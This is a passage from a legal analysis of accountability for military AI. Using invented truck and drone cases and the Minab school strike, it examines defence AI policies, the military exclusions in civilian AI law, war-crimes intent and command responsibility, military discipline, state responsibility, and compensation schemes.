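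Horowitz reads the memorandum more generously, as making commanders responsible for using AI appropriately. The introduction partly supports that reading, since it refers to an unbroken chain of accountability and to precise operations that "minimize harm to civilians". Another section requires AI systems to comply with applicable law, which includes the laws of war. Commanders also keep their existing legal duties regardless of the memorandum. But an introduction does not create a duty, and the drafters could easily have added civilian harm to the list. The old framework required clear human accountability for decisions and actions based on high-impact AI, which would have included the decision to strike the car.

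### Britain and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence has a single policy for all its AI. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024, covers office software and logistics as well as weapons. It implements five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Each major part of the ministry must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and riskier projects need more senior approval.

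The policy therefore applies whenever AI is used, regardless of whether the truck is a weapon or the drone's software is part of one. Like the American safety standard, it names people who must answer for a system. It is broader because it addresses harm that a system causes through the information it gives people, as well as harm from malfunctions. Its weakness is that the ministry writes, applies and supervises it. A bereaved family could cite JSP 936 as evidence of what the ministry should have done, but could not sue simply because an official had ignored it.

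The principles NATO members adopted in 2021 are also broad, applying to AI in defence generally. They cover lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They call for "clear human responsibility" but leave each member to decide who is responsible. They may matter most when allies share software, because a country that receives labels from another's drone can ask how reliable those labels are.

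### Why civilian AI laws leave out the military

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes binding duties on companies and public bodies, including risk management and human oversight for high-risk systems. It does not apply to AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company operates it. Neither invented case would fall under the Act, even if the army belonged to an EU country.

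A product with military uses must meet the Act's requirements if it also has a civilian purpose, as when a company sells face-recognition software to both armies and police forces. Soldiers who use the software at a checkpoint need not follow the Act's rules for users, though they may still benefit from the testing that the company did for the police. The company could avoid the requirements for the software it sells to armies by making a separate, purely military version.

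The Act would also apply if an army used a military AI system for a non-military purpose inside the EU, such as civilian flood relief, even temporarily. This would have a limited effect on driverless trucks, because the Act leaves most requirements for road vehicles to separate vehicle-approval laws.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in 2024, protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It completely excludes "matters relating to national defence". States also need not apply it to national security activities, but in those activities they must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The defence exclusion follows the Council's 1949 founding statute, which keeps national defence outside the organisation's work.

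Supporters of the exclusions have a reasonable case. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and according to the AI Act's preamble, international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. Civilian regulators have little experience of enemy jamming or deception. Detailed filings about a targeting program could reveal how to fool it, and an army under attack may not be able to wait for an outside assessment.

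Those reasons are strongest for software used in combat. They are much weaker for a truck that drives past houses, because a pedestrian detector's performance at dusk is rarely a vital secret and the laws of war contain almost no rules on how to test it. Like Article 36 and Directive 3000.09, the exclusions do not depend on how much danger a system poses to bystanders, so the same perception software can be subject to outside scrutiny in a delivery van but not in an army truck.

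A military that is exempt from a civilian law can still be held to similar standards. The British Ministry of Defence's general safety policy is that, where it has an exemption, its own arrangements should produce results at least as good as the law requires, so far as reasonably practicable. Under such a rule, an army could keep its test data secret but would still have to show someone that its trucks were about as safe as civilian ones.

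## Criminal liability and command responsibility

A safety record can show who accepted a danger, but accepting a known risk is not in itself a crime. To convict someone of a war crime over an attack, prosecutors usually have to prove that the person meant to hit civilians or knew the attack would harm far too many of them. Someone who honestly relies on a wrong software label rarely has that intent or knowledge. That person's superiors are also hard to convict, because command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. Military discipline is a more realistic penalty, and the US used it after its aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz in 2015.

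### The crimes and the mental element

The best-known definitions of war crimes are in the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). Article 8 makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" compared with the expected military advantage. The second crime is narrower than the ordinary rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks that are merely expected to cause excessive harm.

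Article 30 of the *Rome Statute*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A person knows of a circumstance, such as a car being civilian, if they are aware that it exists. In the surveillance drone case, everyone involved in the strike wanted to hit the car, but nobody knew that it was civilian.

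A mistake of fact is a defence under Article 32 of the Rome Statute if it means that the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. The article does not expressly require the mistake to be reasonable. Judges may disbelieve a soldier who claims to have made an absurd mistake, but if they believe the soldier, carelessness alone is not enough to convict. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) describes how, when a human relies on an algorithm, there may be nobody with the guilty mind that the crime requires.

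The crime of disproportionate attack does not cover the drone case either. The strike commander expected no civilian deaths, so he could not know they would be excessive. The same is true of a commander whose software correctly identifies a military target but fails to detect the family next door.

The case is harder if the commander knows the software's error rate. Suppose he approves 100 strikes, each with a 5% chance of hitting a civilian target by mistake. The chance of at least one mistake is more than 99%, so he can be almost sure that he will kill civilians. But he is 95% confident that any given target is military, so a court judging one strike would probably not find that he knew the target was civilian. Perez (2026), in *AI, international law, and the Minab test*, suggests that deliberately using a system with known flaws could imply indirect intent to target civilians. That argument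 would be much stronger if most of the flagged targets were civilian, as can happen when software scans a town with few military targets.

### The dispute over recklessness

A reckless person is aware of a serious, unjustified risk and takes it anyway. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reads Article 30 as excluding recklessness and reports that the ICC took the same view in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader.

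Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, cites authorities for the opposing view that recklessness can be enough for a war crime. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) accepted in 1998 that judges could infer intent from "excessive risk", and in 2003 it held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The jurist Antonio Cassese gave the example of someone who shells a town, taking a high and unjustifiable risk of killing civilians without wanting them to die. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, concludes more cautiously that international tribunals have accepted recklessness only in specific, limited conditions.

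These precedents are of limited use for software errors, because someone who shells a town knows that civilians live there, whereas the aircrew in the drone case thought the car was full of fighters. A closer parallel would be an officer who knows that a tenth of the targets on a list are wrong and strikes all of them without checking. Even then, an American court-martial might not accept recklessness as sufficient, because the American armed forces generally treat "wilfully" as meaning deliberately.

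Accepting a lower mental standard would not close most of the gap. In a 2021 article, summarised in the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, the legal scholar Marta Bo found that even this standard would usually not be met when people and machines work together, because the machine changes what the people perceive. In the drone case, the crew and the strike commander could hardly accept a risk that nobody had told them about. The analyst did not enlarge the image even though she knew that the software made mistakes, so a recklessness standard would expose her to liability more than the crew or the commander.

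The Rome Statute does not make the failure to check a crime, though prosecutors might prefer to charge it. Rona (2026), who took part in drafting the International Criminal Court's detailed definitions of crimes, writes in *The Iranian School Strike* that the drafters deliberately left out the duty of precautions because they thought it too vague for criminal punishment. Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* therefore goes too far in stating, without qualification, that a reckless failure to take precautions is a war crime.

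### Why the truck accident is not an attack

Both war crimes require an attack, meaning an act of violence against the adversary. The supply truck was delivering water when it hit the family. However careless the army was, nobody used the truck for violence, so nobody committed either crime. The answer would be different if a soldier had deliberately steered it into a crowd.

Ordinary criminal law is more promising because it can punish carelessness. An American court-martial can try involuntary manslaughter, which requires culpable negligence, and negligent homicide, which requires a lesser degree of negligence. The battalion commander is the most plausible defendant. She knew that people lived along the road, had read about a near miss there and broke the closed-route limit. She would argue that shelling had closed the usual route, that soldiers needed water, and that nobody had shown her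 the test results. The case against the supervisor is much weaker because he followed his unit's instruction to wait a minute for the video.

When an army is stationed in an allied country, an agreement between the two states usually settles who may try its soldiers. These agreements commonly give the visiting army the first right to prosecute acts committed on duty, so the villagers' own prosecutors might never get the case.

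A careless truck driver can be easier to convict than a careless planner of a strike, even if the strike kills more people. Kumar quotes Cox, a retired US military lawyer, who says that applying American murder and manslaughter charges to targeting decisions is like forcing "a square peg through a round hole". Strikes are meant to kill, and a soldier who reasonably believes the target is military is doing a lawful job.

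### How command responsibility works

Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines when they murdered thousands of civilians in 1944 and 1945. An American military commission sentenced him to death, although prosecutors had no direct proof that he had ordered the killings or known about them. His lawyers argued that the American advance had cut him off from his troops. The US Supreme Court let the conviction stand in 1946. On its broadest reading, the case would make a commander guilty just for losing control of his forces, but later law requires more for a conviction.

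Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches by people under their control. Under Article 86, superiors may face "penal or disciplinary responsibility" for a subordinate's breach if they had information that should have alerted them to it and did not do everything feasible to prevent or punish it.

The ICTY set out the elements of command responsibility in the Čelebići case, which concerned a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed and tortured detainees. The superior must have effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes, and formal rank is not enough. The judges convicted the camp's commander but acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who coordinated forces in the area, because he did not control the camp.

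A superior must also know about the crimes or have reason to know. The appeal judges in Čelebići held in 2001 that a superior has reason to know only if information available to him would put him on notice of the crimes. Merely failing to look for such information is not a crime. Article 28 of the Rome Statute is stricter for military commanders, who are liable if they "should have known" that their forces were committing crimes or about to do so. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes.

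Finally, the superior must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, punish them or refer them to investigators. Under Article 28, the crimes must also result from the superior's failure to control the forces properly. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, for murder, rape and pillage by his fighters in the Central African Republic. Two years later the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it was for a distant commander to investigate troops in a foreign country.

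### Where command responsibility fails

The most serious obstacle to command responsibility in the drone case is that no subordinate committed a crime. Prosecutors need not convict the subordinate first, but they must prove that someone under the commander's control committed a crime. The best reply is that Article 86 of Additional Protocol I covers a subordinate's "breach", which is wider than a crime and can include a failure to take precautions. The analyst sought no second source, and the strike commander had ten minutes to spare, so a superior who knew of and tolerated such habits could face discipline under that article. A prison sentence would still require a suitable offence in national law.

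Lawyers also cannot solve the problem by treating the software as the subordinate, because Article 28 refers to "forces" that commit crimes, and a program cannot form the intent that a crime requires. A better argument is that software is equipment, so the officer who decides to use it should answer directly for that decision. This argument works well for an officer who knowingly uses a dangerous tool, but the officers in the drone case did not know how dangerous theirs was.

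People who maintain databases or sell software usually work outside the commander's control. The head of US Central Command cannot punish a Palantir engineer, and the Defense Intelligence Agency has its own leadership. This separation mattered after the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three Chinese journalists. American planners had used outdated maps and databases. A committee advising the ICTY's prosecutor recommended against an investigation. It thought the aircrew should not be held responsible, because they had been given the wrong target, and that it was inappropriate to blame senior leaders for wrong information they had received from another agency.

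The best reply to this is that every institution has its own superiors. The head of an intelligence agency controls its analysts, and a contractor working under an officer's direct orders may fall under that officer's effective control. But a superior's liability still depends on a subordinate's crime. An analyst who carelessly left an entry unchanged in 2019 committed no war crime, so the analyst's superior has none to answer for either.

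Proving that a commander had notice is also difficult. The intelligence commander in the drone case had read that the software mislabelled 2% of civilian vehicles, but the purchasing office had not passed on the 11% figure for loaded ones. Even if he had seen the higher figure, he would have known only about mistakes, whereas Article 28 requires that he should have known about crimes. That standard still discourages commanders from avoiding bad news. In an early decision in the Bemba case, the ICC read it as requiring them to seek information actively, though lawyers dispute how far that duty goes. Reports of earlier mistaken strikes would help to establish notice, which is another reason to worry when an army cuts the staff who count civilian deaths.

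Responsibility may also be divided among so many people that none of them has enough of it to be criminally liable. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. In the drone case, the purchasing office knew the error rate, the strike commander knew that he had time, and the crew saw the objects on the roof. A court cannot combine what each of them knew into one guilty mind. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's description of a targeting process in which everyone involved can blame someone else's estimate, order or intelligence.

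Some countries can convict organisations, which avoids the need to find one guilty person. Britain's corporate manslaughter law covers the Ministry of Defence but exempts combat operations and work that supports them. The International Criminal Court can try only individuals.

### Do existing duties already suffice?

Some lawyers think the gaps in criminal liability matter less than critics suggest. Kevin Jon Heller argues that soldiers have always made mistakes for which nobody is criminally liable, so autonomous weapons create a new problem only if they widen that gap. Bo accepts that the gap already exists but disputes that it is inevitable. People often describe a strike as a mistake when it resulted from a failure that the organisation could have corrected.

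Others point out that commanders do much more than punish crimes after they happen. Nasu (2025) distinguishes how courts apply the law from how armies apply it during operations, through training and supervision under responsible command. When armies apply it this way, command responsibility can prevent harm without a trial. For example, an intelligence commander who trained analysts to check the original image could have saved the people in the car.

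The duty to verify targets may already cover the AI tools that process commanders' intelligence. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), Natali Gbele argues that commanders must assess the reliability of these tools as well as the intelligence itself. She cites a report in which the ICTY committee said that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information on targets.

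This is a sound account of what commanders should do, but a commander can breach the duty to verify without committing an offence that the ICC could try. The duty also has little effect on people who never command anyone, such as the official who wrote the drone software's manual.

### Developers, analysts and officials as accomplices

A supplier who sells the means of committing a crime can be guilty as an accomplice, but only if they know that the sale will help someone commit it. Article 25 of the Rome Statute requires a person who aids a crime to act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. International tribunals applying customary law have often accepted knowledge that the help would assist the crime as enough. In 1946 a British military court sentenced two German suppliers of poison gas to death because they knew that the SS was using it to murder people.

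The company in the drone case is far from meeting this standard because it measured and reported the fault. The analyst contributed to the strike, but there was no crime for her to assist, and she did not know that the car was civilian.

The purchasing official withheld the most important figure from the people who needed it. If he had wanted the army to kill civilians, he could have been liable even though the crew was innocent, because Article 25 also covers someone who commits a crime through another person who is not guilty. But he only wanted a simple display and a short manual. Charging him for what he failed to do would raise another problem. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) notes that liability for committing a crime by omission seems limited to crimes defined by a result, such as a death. But the Rome Statute defines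 unlawful attacks by the act of directing or launching them.

### The moral crumple zone

When nobody senior is clearly guilty, the person nearest the machine may take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming a human operator who had little control protects the technology and its makers. Bo cites aviation research that found responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

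A civilian case closely resembles that of the supply truck. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road. The software detected her but kept changing how it classified her. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators had criticised Uber's safety culture.

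Vasquez had been looking away from the road, so not every operator is a scapegoat. The truck's supervisor has a much better excuse. The army gave him two days' training, four trucks to watch and an instruction to wait when the video failed. The analyst in the drone case falls between them. She could have enlarged the image, but she was watching six feeds and the purchasing office had removed the score that might have made her hesitate.

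### Military discipline and the Kunduz precedent

Military law can punish failures that are not war crimes. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* proposes Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the American military's criminal code, as the realistic basis for charges over Minab. Under it, prosecutors can charge a service member with dereliction of duty if they had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person meant to harm civilians. Commanders can also reprimand someone, remove them from a post or order more training without a trial.

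On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz instead of its intended target, a building that the Taliban had seized. According to the military's account, the aircraft took off early without a full briefing, and a communications failure kept the crew from receiving data that would have identified the hospital. The coordinates first led the crew to an open field, so they looked for a building that matched the description they had and chose the hospital. When the targeting system later pointed to the correct building, they trusted the description instead. Hospital staff phoned to report the attack while it was still happening.

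Investigators of the Kunduz strike found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the laws of war. Kumar reports that they concluded no one had committed a war crime, because the military reserves that label for intentional acts. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Service Members Disciplined for Kunduz Strike*, the military punished 16 people, including a general, and sent five people home, including an officer removed from command.

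Those penalties were light for 42 deaths, but other mistaken strikes have led to even less. Nobody was punished for the 2021 Kabul drone strike. After the embassy bombing in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The Belgrade case is a useful precedent for database errors because the agency penalised people who supplied the target rather than those who bombed it.

Discipline also has weaknesses. The Uniform Code of Military Justice applies mainly to service members, so a civilian analyst may be fired but not court-martialed, and a private company faces neither penalty. Superiors decide whether to discipline someone, and some of them may share the blame for the harm. Victims' families usually learn little about reprimands and have no right to demand one.

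The table applies criminal law and military discipline to the hypothetical cases, assuming that the army has rules like those of the US military and that everyone involved, except the companies, is a service member.

| Person | Criminal liability | Discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Truck: battalion commander | No war crime, but possibly manslaughter or negligent homicide | Strong case. She broke a limit that she knew about. |
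| Truck: supervisor | Very unlikely | Weak case. He followed instructions. |
| Truck: purchasing official | Unlikely, since he restricted the truck to closed routes | Possible, if it was his job to pass on the test results |
| Drone: analyst | No war crime unless recklessness is enough, and doubtful even then | Plausible. She did not mention that the label came from software. |
| Drone: intelligence commander | No command responsibility without a subordinate's crime | Possible, for a vague order on second sources |
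| Drone: strike commander | No war crime, since he thought the car was military | Plausible. He had ten minutes to check. |
| Drone: aircrew | Very unlikely | Weak case |
| Drone: purchasing official | Unlikely | Strong case. He left the 11% figure out of the manual. |
| Both companies | Very unlikely, since they reported the faults | None |

### Legal analyses of the Minab strike

Lawyers who have analysed the strike on the school in Minab mostly agree that the US broke the laws of war, but disagree about whether anyone committed a crime. Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force legal officer, is among the more cautious. His *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) lists the questions an inquiry must answer, including which information planners did not consider and whether anyone's doubts reached the people who decided on the strike. By contrast, Marta Bo argues in the Asser Institute's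 *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that the failures were so obvious that it would be hard to deny intent or conscious acceptance of the risk.

| Analysis | Did the strike break the laws of war? | Was it a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Boothby | Apparently, because it hit civilians and a civilian object | Only if someone intentionally directed it at them with the required knowledge |
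| Just Security | Yes | Probably not, on the facts known in March. Dereliction of duty is more realistic. |
| Perez | Yes, mainly the duty of precautions | No, because intent is missing |
| Kumar | Likely | Possibly, if individuals were reckless enough |
| Asser Institute | Yes, through serious failures of precaution | Possibly, since gross failures can be evidence of intent or recklessness |
| Rona | Almost certainly | Doubtful under international law, but yes under American law |

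Bo is right that a gross failure to check can be evidence of a guilty mind, since a planner might avoid looking because he suspects what he will find. But her conclusion seems too strong. The painted walls and playground were obvious to anyone who looked at a recent image, and no public evidence shows that the planners looked at one. Over 100 US-based experts in international law were more careful in April, saying that the strike could be a war crime if evidence of recklessness emerged.

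Rona's argument about American law is the most original. The US War Crimes Act incorporates a 1907 treaty rule that attackers must take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity. Rona thinks this list can cover a school and concludes that failing to take adequate precautions is a crime. This reading is possible, but the list does not mention schools, and American judges tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Rona is right, a future administration could bring charges at any time, because the act allows the death penalty for war crimes that cause death, and crimes punishable by death have no time limit for prosecution.

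The ICC has no jurisdiction, because neither the US nor Iran has joined it. Other countries could in principle prosecute Americans who travel there, if their laws allow it. Rona thinks policymakers are more exposed than the people who fired the missile, who would be liable only if they knew their orders were unlawful or the orders were obviously so. Hegseth's remarks about "stupid rules of engagement" could become evidence, but prosecutors would have to show that the remarks led to changes that caused the strike.

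Just Security doubts that command responsibility would apply, but it describes Article 28 as requiring that a commander knew of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information, which is the test for civilian superiors such as Hegseth. A military commander can also be liable if he should have known, so the standard for an admiral is lower than Just Security suggests. Its conclusion probably still holds, because prosecutors would need to prove that a subordinate committed a crime.

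Most of these analyses date from March and April, before CNN's sources described ignored alerts. The alerts could change the assessment, depending on their content. A general reminder to re-verify old intelligence would support a charge of dereliction and perhaps a finding of recklessness. A specific warning that the building might be a school would come much closer to establishing knowledge. Just Security raises a similar question about the later missiles. Someone who saw children after the first explosion and could still have stopped the next strike could not claim an honest mistake, but no public evidence shows that anyone was in that position.

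Investigators may have lost some of the evidence they need. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that a full intelligence review could have provided evidence of fault, though not conclusive evidence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. Dereliction charges generally have a five-year limit, so if an analyst or supervisor mishandled the warning about the school in 2019, a court-martial could probably no longer try them.

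## State responsibility, compensation and suits against contractors

A state can owe compensation for a civilian's death if its forces broke one of its international obligations, even if no soldier committed a crime. But a bereaved family can seldom force the state to pay. Payment usually depends on claims schemes, which compensate for road accidents much more readily than for mistaken strikes. Some families can also try to sue the company that built the system. In April 2026 the US Supreme Court made such suits easier when the company did something the military had neither ordered nor authorised.

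### Attribution

The main rules are in articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Soldiers are part of the state, so their acts on duty are the state's acts, even when they exceed their authority. The battalion commander in the truck case broke the closed-route limit, but that does not prevent the journey from being attributed to her government. Additional Protocol I also makes a party to a war responsible for "all acts" by members of its armed forces.

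The articles refer only to human conduct. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that attribution needs a causal link between something a person did and the breach, even when AI is involved. If an operator can see the target and uses software only as a visual aid, the operator's conduct provides the link. If an air-defence system fires automatically, the link is the decision to switch it on and set its limits, because an operator with only seconds to abort has little influence.

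Decision-support software falls between these two. The operator formally decides, but may be unable to judge the software's recommendation. Boutin would then rely on the conduct of the officials who adopted the system, who in the drone case would be those in the purchasing office. Boutin also considers future machines so independent that no human link remains. A state could treat them as its agents, but Boutin warns that this might encourage people to think of software as a legal person. Boutin concludes that states face no responsibility gap.

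That conclusion is right, but the search for a causal link seems unnecessary, because in the commission's own commentary, attribution is a legal question separate from factual causation. If soldiers send out a truck or fire a missile, the act is the state's, however the software reached its result. This would be true even of Boutin's imagined machine, because soldiers would still have chosen to use it.

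Accounts of the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 disagree about whether the ship's computers or its crew made the mistake. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes that the ship's Aegis combat system mislabelled the airliner with the icon of a fighter jet. Kahn and colleagues write that the computers were right and the crew trusted its own mistaken judgement. An engineer would need to know which account is correct, but attribution to the United States is the same either way, because the ship and the crew both belonged to the US Navy.

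Attributing conduct to a state is harder when the people involved are outside its armed forces. If a state gives targeting software to a militia, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) requires proof that the state directed or enforced the militia's violations, whereas the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted proof of overall control of the group. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) prefers the tribunal's test for AI because opaque software makes specific direction extremely difficult to prove. This concern is reasonable for militias, but it does not apply to a state's own army, whose conduct is attributed to the state without proof of control.

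A state can also be responsible for knowingly helping another state break the law. Suppose the surveillance drone belonged to one ally and the armed aircraft to another. The first ally would probably not be responsible for a single mistake it did not foresee. But Boutin argues that repeated targeting mistakes can give a state the necessary knowledge, so an ally that kept sending labels after several strikes on farmers would find it much harder to deny responsibility.

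### When a mistake is a breach

Harm alone does not make a state responsible. Crootof accepts that a state should answer only for wrongful acts, but points out that this leaves a loophole for accidents in war. However, the commission's articles require intent to harm or negligence only if the broken rule does, so the argument is mostly about what each rule requires.

An officer who did everything feasible to verify a target but still misidentified it has not breached the duty of precautions. Lawyers disagree about whether the mistake breaches the separate rule of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians.

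Some read that rule literally and conclude that hitting a civilian car is a breach whatever the crew believed. They point out that Additional Protocol I adds "wilfully" when it defines the serious crime of attacking civilians, which suggests that the basic rule does not depend on intent. Others reply that directing an attack at civilians implies some intent, and that an honest and reasonable mistake removes it.

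Modest authority supports the second view. In 2005 a commission deciding claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia declined to hold Eritrea responsible for some shelling of civilian property, because the evidence did not suggest an intention to target civilians or other unlawful conduct. In 2017 the High Court in London described distinction as a ban on "intentional attacks against civilians". Israel, New Zealand and the United States have also interpreted the rule as requiring intent.

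Compensation practice does not settle whether honest mistakes are lawful. Governments often pay for such mistakes without accepting legal responsibility, which could mean they consider them lawful, but they also pay on the same terms for attacks that were plainly unlawful.

The second view seems closer to what states accept, but it helps a state only if the mistake was reasonable. It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. In the drone case, the strike commander thought an analyst had identified the car, but the purchasing office knew that the software mislabelled 11% of civilian vehicles with loaded roofs. If a court considered only what the commander knew, an army could improve its legal position by telling him less. A better test is what the state as a whole knew and could feasibly have passed on.

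*Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* traces verification back to much earlier choices: which groups of people or objects are lawful targets, whether software or soldiers will sort them, and which features the software will use. Each choice changes the chance of hitting a civilian, so a state that verified targets only on the day of the strike may have missed its best opportunities to reduce that risk. This is a good reply to a government that could object that the duty of precautions binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", not purchasing officials.

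The state in the drone case would probably be responsible even on the more lenient view, because the strike commander had time for another check. It could hardly plead force majeure, an unforeseen event that makes compliance impossible, because that plea fails if the state's own conduct helped cause the situation.

According to Völkerrechtsblog, an internal American report on the Minab strike attributed the misidentification to "human error" rather than technology. That may be a defence for the software's maker, but not for the state, which is responsible for its planners as well as its equipment.

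A breach is less certain in the truck case, because the collision was not an attack. The family's best arguments are the duty to take constant care to spare civilians and the right to life under human rights treaties. Governments and courts disagree about how far those treaties apply to an army's conduct abroad. The visiting army may also have broken its agreement with the host country. NATO's, for example, requires visiting forces to respect local law.

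### Whether fielding an untested system is itself a breach

A state can in principle be responsible before its system hurts anyone, because a breach does not have to cause damage. Boutin derives a duty to check military AI from Article 36, from the Geneva Conventions' duty to ensure respect for the laws of war, and from human rights law. A state buying a system would have to seek information from the seller and test the product itself, since "wilful blindness is not an excuse". If the system could not comply with the law, the state would have to stop the project or give humans a larger role.

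Human Rights Watch goes further and argues that fielding a system without sufficient understanding of its behaviour "precludes compliance" with the laws of war. That seems too strong as a general claim, because a poorly tested program may still label every target correctly. A more convincing claim is that poor testing removes the defence of reasonable mistake. A government that never measured its software's error rate can hardly argue that relying on the software was reasonable.

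A state that has joined Additional Protocol I clearly breaches it by skipping an Article 36 review of a system that is a weapon, means or method of warfare. The wider duty to test is plausible but vague. No treaty specifies how many trials are enough or what error rate is acceptable, so a state could argue that almost any testing met the standard.

The armies in the invented cases had test results but failed to act on them or pass them on. That should count as a breach of the duty to test, which would be pointless if officials could ignore the results.

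Other governments will rarely learn about such failures before an accident. If one did, the most useful remedy would probably be an order to stop, since a responsible state must end a continuing breach and, where appropriate, guarantee not to repeat it. The army might then have to withdraw the drone's software until it had restored the confidence scores and corrected the manual. Boutin also raises the possibility of strict liability, which would apply even to a state that had taken care, but this would require new rules.

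### Who can claim reparation

A responsible state owes full reparation, which can include money, an apology and the restoration of what it destroyed. Usually only another state can claim reparation, so a bereaved family must persuade its own government to act. In the invented cases, the host country depends on the visiting army for its defence, so its government may prefer a quiet payment to a public accusation.

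Courts offer limited help. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the US withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s. If a victim's family sued a foreign government in the courts of the family's own country, state immunity would usually block the claim. The ICJ held in 2012 that Italy had to respect Germany's immunity even in cases about Nazi war crimes.

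States do compensate other states when a government presses hard. Iran took the US to the ICJ over Flight 655 under a treaty on civil aviation. In 1996 the US settled without admitting liability and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranian victims, about $250,000 each. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the US paid China $4.5 million for the people killed and injured. That strike is a closer precedent for Minab, because it also began with outdated data.

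### A claim by the truck's victims

Suppose the army in the truck case is American. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence, but it excludes claims arising from the military's "combatant activities" in wartime and from discretionary decisions such as the choice of a helicopter design. It also excludes any claim arising in a foreign country, which is enough to defeat the family's suit. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court applied this exception to all injuries suffered abroad, even if the decisive mistake happened in the US. The suit would therefore fail even if the family showed that an office in Virginia had refused to pay for a fix.

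The Foreign Claims Act offers a better chance. The U.S. Code's *Property loss; personal injury or death* allows commissions of military officers or employees to pay up to $100,000 on a claim for harm caused by noncombat activities abroad. The Treasury can pay more in some cases. The family would file within two years, with evidence of the deaths and the resulting losses. The commission would decide whether the accident falls under the act and how much to pay. Since the act covers deaths "incident to" noncombat activities, the family should not have to prove which soldier or engineer was at fault.

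The army might argue that the accident resulted indirectly from combat, because shelling had closed the usual route. That argument seems weak for a truck carrying water 30 kilometres behind the front, but it would be stronger if the truck had been speeding away from an attack. The act makes an exception for aircraft, allowing claims for accidents and malfunctions on the way to or from a combat mission. A family whose house was hit by a malfunctioning military drone might therefore have a claim even if the flight was indirectly related to combat.

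Claimants have no legal right to these payments in the ordinary sense. The act's stated purpose is to maintain "friendly relations" with other countries, and the commission's decision is normally final. Still, the act provides a working procedure with a fixed authority to pay.

Many visiting forces follow a different procedure under an agreement with the host country. Under NATO's status-of-forces agreement, the family would claim from the host government, which would assess the claim as if its own army had caused the accident. The host would pay the family and, if the visiting state alone was responsible, recover 75% from that state. The host would then pay $100,000 of a $400,000 award. The family would make its claim in its own language and under its own law, without waiting for the two governments to settle their accounts.

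The agreement's wording suits driverless vehicles well because it covers acts and omissions by soldiers on duty and any other "occurrence" for which the visiting force is legally responsible. A claim therefore need not identify a driver or show that the supervisor did anything wrong. If local law made a vehicle's owner liable for accidents regardless of fault, it would hardly matter whether a software error caused the accident.

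NATO's procedure does not cover "war damage" during hostilities to which the alliance's treaty applies. The agreement does not define "war damage" precisely, so it is unclear whether some supply accidents count. The U.S. Code also bars the US from reimbursing a host country for claims that arise "directly or indirectly" from American forces' acts in combat. The host could still choose to compensate the family, but it might have to pay the whole amount itself.

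### A claim by the drone's victims

The three people in the car died in a deliberate strike, so the combat exclusion in each of these schemes would apply to their families' claims. The families could probably hope only for an ex gratia payment, which a government makes without admitting legal wrongdoing. The US military also calls these condolence or solatia payments.

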